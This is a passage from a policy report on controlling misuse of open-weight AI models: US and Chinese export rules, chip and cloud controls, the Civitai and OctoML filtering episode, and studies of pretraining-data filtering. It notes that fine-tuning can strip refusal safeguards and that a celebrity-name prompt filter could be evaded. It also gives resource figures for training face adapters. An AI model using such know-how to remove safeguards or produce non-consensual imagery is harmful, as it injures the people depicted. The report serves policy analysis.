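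Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October 2026 the American government had neither banned Chinese models nor put a developer on its Entity List for using American models' answers to copy them. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, but *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) presents a listing as a way to cut off Americans' access to a Chinese company's technology. That is doubtful, at least for downloadable models, because Zhipu is already on the list and still publishes weights that anyone can download. An American standards agency has called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

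Officials have since discussed a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in the hope that publicity will deter them. In mid-November it was unclear whether this would become a formal rule, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would be easy to enforce against Airbnb. It would not stop attackers, and it would be harder to apply to a company that buys software containing a renamed model, because the company may not know where the model came from.

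Two bills take different routes:

- The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes one that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

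Neither appears to have become law. A power to block a release would be most useful for downloadable models, but it would mainly bind American developers, since a Chinese company can publish from China.

The House committees make the strongest case for action. They warn that a model, once downloaded, can pass into other products under a new name, and that replacing it may take months. They also write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had found that the model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Yet the first headings in the committees' recommendations are about building an American alternative and finding out which models companies run.

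That order of priorities reflects the main argument against a ban. The committees accept that the United States has no open model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so a ban would raise costs for companies that use them lawfully. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage American developers to publish weights. 10a Labs traced 57 per cent of altered models to Western base models and 38 per cent to Chinese ones, so a ban would not affect most of them. Foreign attackers could also still use copies outside the United States. The case for limiting Chinese models in power grids or government offices is better, because their operators are easy to find and can be made to replace a model they depend on.

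### China's draft export rules

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) also reports that Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control in May. Developers of basic open models would only file a notice, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay unpublished or inside China.

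The draft that followed on 16 October is gentler towards open releases. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until 15 November. In an interview published the same day, the ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would treat a restricted model:

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
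|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As an open-source release | Needs a licence, which is nearly automatic |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Needs a licence |

Italy acted against DeepSeek's service, but not the downloadable model, because it wanted to protect what users typed. China wants to know where its technology goes, so it proposes to supervise transfers of the technology and leave the service alone.

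Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that a social media account linked to state television said AI companies could continue their business "as usual". No final list appeared to be public in early December.

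The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ministry argues that attackers could use these technologies against essential systems anywhere, and the American committees have much the same concern. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that happens to be good at such work. If it did, China could stop a dangerous release before the first download, which no foreign government can do. But such a ban would badly hurt researchers and companies abroad that rely on Chinese models, and Chinese developers would lose the wide use that open releases have brought them.

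The ministry would also exclude any technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The rules would therefore not apply to R1, which people had been downloading for almost two years by then.

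## Computing power: from export controls to a home graphics card

Even a model that is already public, such as R1, needs a computer to run, and advanced chips are much harder to copy or smuggle than files. The United States has therefore tried to control who can use these chips. Whether such controls can limit the misuse of downloadable models depends on how much computing power each kind of misuse takes.

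### The cost of a base model, an adapter and a picture

Hawkins and colleagues used model pages and online tutorials to find out what it takes to train an adapter. It takes as few as 20 photographs of a person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes, though some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs. The researchers did not train an adapter to check these figures, and the 15 minutes comes from a video that may show the process at its fastest. They think a consumer-grade laptop is enough, which is optimistic because most laptops have much less graphics memory. Some desktop gaming cards have 24 gigabytes.

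Suppose such a card performs 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) operations a second. In one hour it performs:

10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The card would have to run for almost 3,200 years to perform that many.

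The developers of Stable Diffusion reported that training the first version took about 150,000 hours on data-centre chips. If those chips also averaged 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the home card needs ten seconds to make a picture, the steps compare as follows:

| Step | Time on one chip or card | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model at the AI Act's threshold | Almost 3,200 years | 10²⁵ |
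| Training the first Stable Diffusion | 17 years | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Training an adapter | 15 minutes | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Generating a picture | 10 seconds | 10¹⁵ |

Computing power is therefore scarce only for training a base model. Even then, a threshold designed for the largest language models would not cover Stable Diffusion, whose training fell below it by a factor of nearly 200. To limit the production of adapters or pictures by restricting computing power, a state would have to restrict the graphics cards that people use for games and video editing.

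### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which gives it power over much of the world's supply.

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them in other countries and use them over the internet to train models. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that American officials decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power supplied this way.

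A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has narrowed this gap since 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The agency is accepting comments until January 2027, so details may change.

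Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the home card works with 16-bit numbers, it scores 100 × 16 = 1,600. The threshold equals 7,500 such cards, so someone who rents a single card to train an adapter is far below it.

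The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next base model. The agency's stated concerns are weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. If Chinese developers trained fewer or weaker models, attackers would eventually have less capable ones to download, but so would the companies and researchers who use Chinese models lawfully. The effect of export controls so far is hard to judge. Chinese developers became the leading suppliers of downloadable language models while the earlier controls were in force, but they might have released better models without those controls.

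In 2023 the export controls also came to cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a slightly slower version with the same memory, which should be just as suitable for training an adapter.

### The abandoned rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the same agency issued a rule that covered models as well as chips. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), it required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out models whose weights were freely available.

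The Bureau of Industry and Security considered model weights valuable, and its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set strict security conditions to protect them. Foreign data centres that wanted general approval to receive chips had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, limit how fast data could leave those machines, and have no windows in the main server areas. But the conditions exempted the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so an American developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them for everyone.

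The rule exempted published weights because American export law generally does not control published information, and a licence requirement for publication would have invited the free-speech objection that Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. A developer that sells access to its model also has little commercial reason to give the weights away. The rule could have made it harder for foreign companies to obtain closed models, but it would have done nothing about the misuse of downloadable ones.

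Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month the official in charge, Jeffery Kessler, told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. It remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, along with the export category for model weights.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

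Someone without a suitable card can rent one from a cloud company. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would also have let the government restrict access for particular people or countries. According to the National Law Review, companies and their foreign resellers would have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

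The reporting duty would not have applied to an adapter of an actress's face, but the identity check could have helped police identify its maker. If the Spaniard in the earlier example had trained his adapter on an American company's computers, the company would have known his name, and police could have asked for it. He could have avoided the check by using his own graphics card or a cloud company outside the American rules.

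Every other foreign customer, including students and small businesses, would also have had to prove their identity. The proposal covered only foreigners, so an American could still have trained the same adapter without an identity check. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

### OctoML and Civitai

A service that generates pictures for people without a suitable card needs chips of its own or a supplier.

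In 2023 Civitai relied on a company called OctoML, which used servers rented from Amazon to generate pictures from the prompts visitors typed on Civitai's site. On 5 December that year 404 Media reported leaked messages in which OctoML executives acknowledged that some of these pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes what the two companies did over the following days.

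Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words. In 404 Media's tests, the block worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but not for some other celebrities. Civitai also introduced a small add-on that steered the model away from drawing children whenever a prompt had a mature theme. According to an archived page, the site had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of 5 December.

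OctoML then added its own filter, which refused even the prompt "woman nude". Civitai warned its users that the filter would probably block harmless pictures too, and encouraged them to complain to OctoML. Soon afterwards OctoML ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "safe and responsible use of AI".

By that Saturday, Civitai said it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day. Many companies can generate pictures for a website, but Civitai needed five months to restore card payments in 2025.

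OctoML probably had more influence over Civitai's pictures while it was the supplier than after it left. It saw every prompt and could block any result, so its filter applied immediately to everyone who used Civitai's generator. When it left, that control passed to the next supplier. A supplier that stays and filters out only illegal requests could do more good than one that leaves, though it would have to accept some legal risk.

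Amazon was less able to do this. A cloud company that only rents out machines does not normally inspect its customers' prompts, so it would mostly have to choose between keeping the whole service and dropping it. It may not know that it supplies a nudification site. The surveys of such sites identified the companies that deliver their web pages, which may not be the companies whose chips generate the images.

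### Filtering the training data

Computing power is scarcest when a developer trains a base model, so a state could ask that developer to make the model harder to misuse before releasing it. Relatively few companies can afford to train a good base model, and any safeguard in the weights is copied along with the file. The European Union already lists cleaning training data as a possible safeguard under its ban.

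A model trained to refuse certain requests still has the underlying ability, so fine-tuning can undo the refusal training. Filtering removes the relevant material from the data before training, so the model never acquires the ability.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models, using knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The researchers filtered such material out of the models' training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. They resisted every attack but one better than models with other safeguards did, and that attack was surprisingly effective in one of the two kinds of test. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text weakened some of the other safeguards but did not restore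 the filtered knowledge.

The researchers also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. And although 300 million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning, it is a small fraction of what a developer uses to train a base model, so a determined group with the missing material could probably afford it. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to collect.

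*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that learn patterns in proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. That difference is encouraging because the most capable models are also the most worrying, but scientists working on vaccines would lose the same abilities. The study still describes the protection of open-weight models as "an unsolved problem".

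Neither study tested image models, and filtering may work less well on them. Nude pictures are easy to find, so users have plenty of material for restoring what a developer removed. Adding a particular face takes only about 20 photographs, and no developer can leave out every face that someone might add later. Once one skilled person has restored the missing ability, everyone else can download the resulting adapter. Filtering may work better against CSAM, because the missing images are illegal to collect. But a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may combine the two, so a careful developer would have to leave out one of them.

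In November 2022, Stability AI filtered most sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company loosened it for the next version a few weeks later. Many users stayed with the older models. Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years later.

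Safeguards in new models still matter because many hobbyists switch when a better model appears. The German company Black Forest Labs released its image model Flux in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity adapters to Civitai jumped that month. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample for December, 44 per cent of the Flux adapters depicted real people. If Flux had been much harder to adapt to sexual images, its users would have had to choose between better pictures and easier misuse. Such a safeguard would work only until another developer released an equally good model without it.

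Few developers of downloadable models seem to prepare for what users may do to the models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for testing such models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

The American government has not filled this gap. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary review process for advanced models, but the process apparently left out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models.
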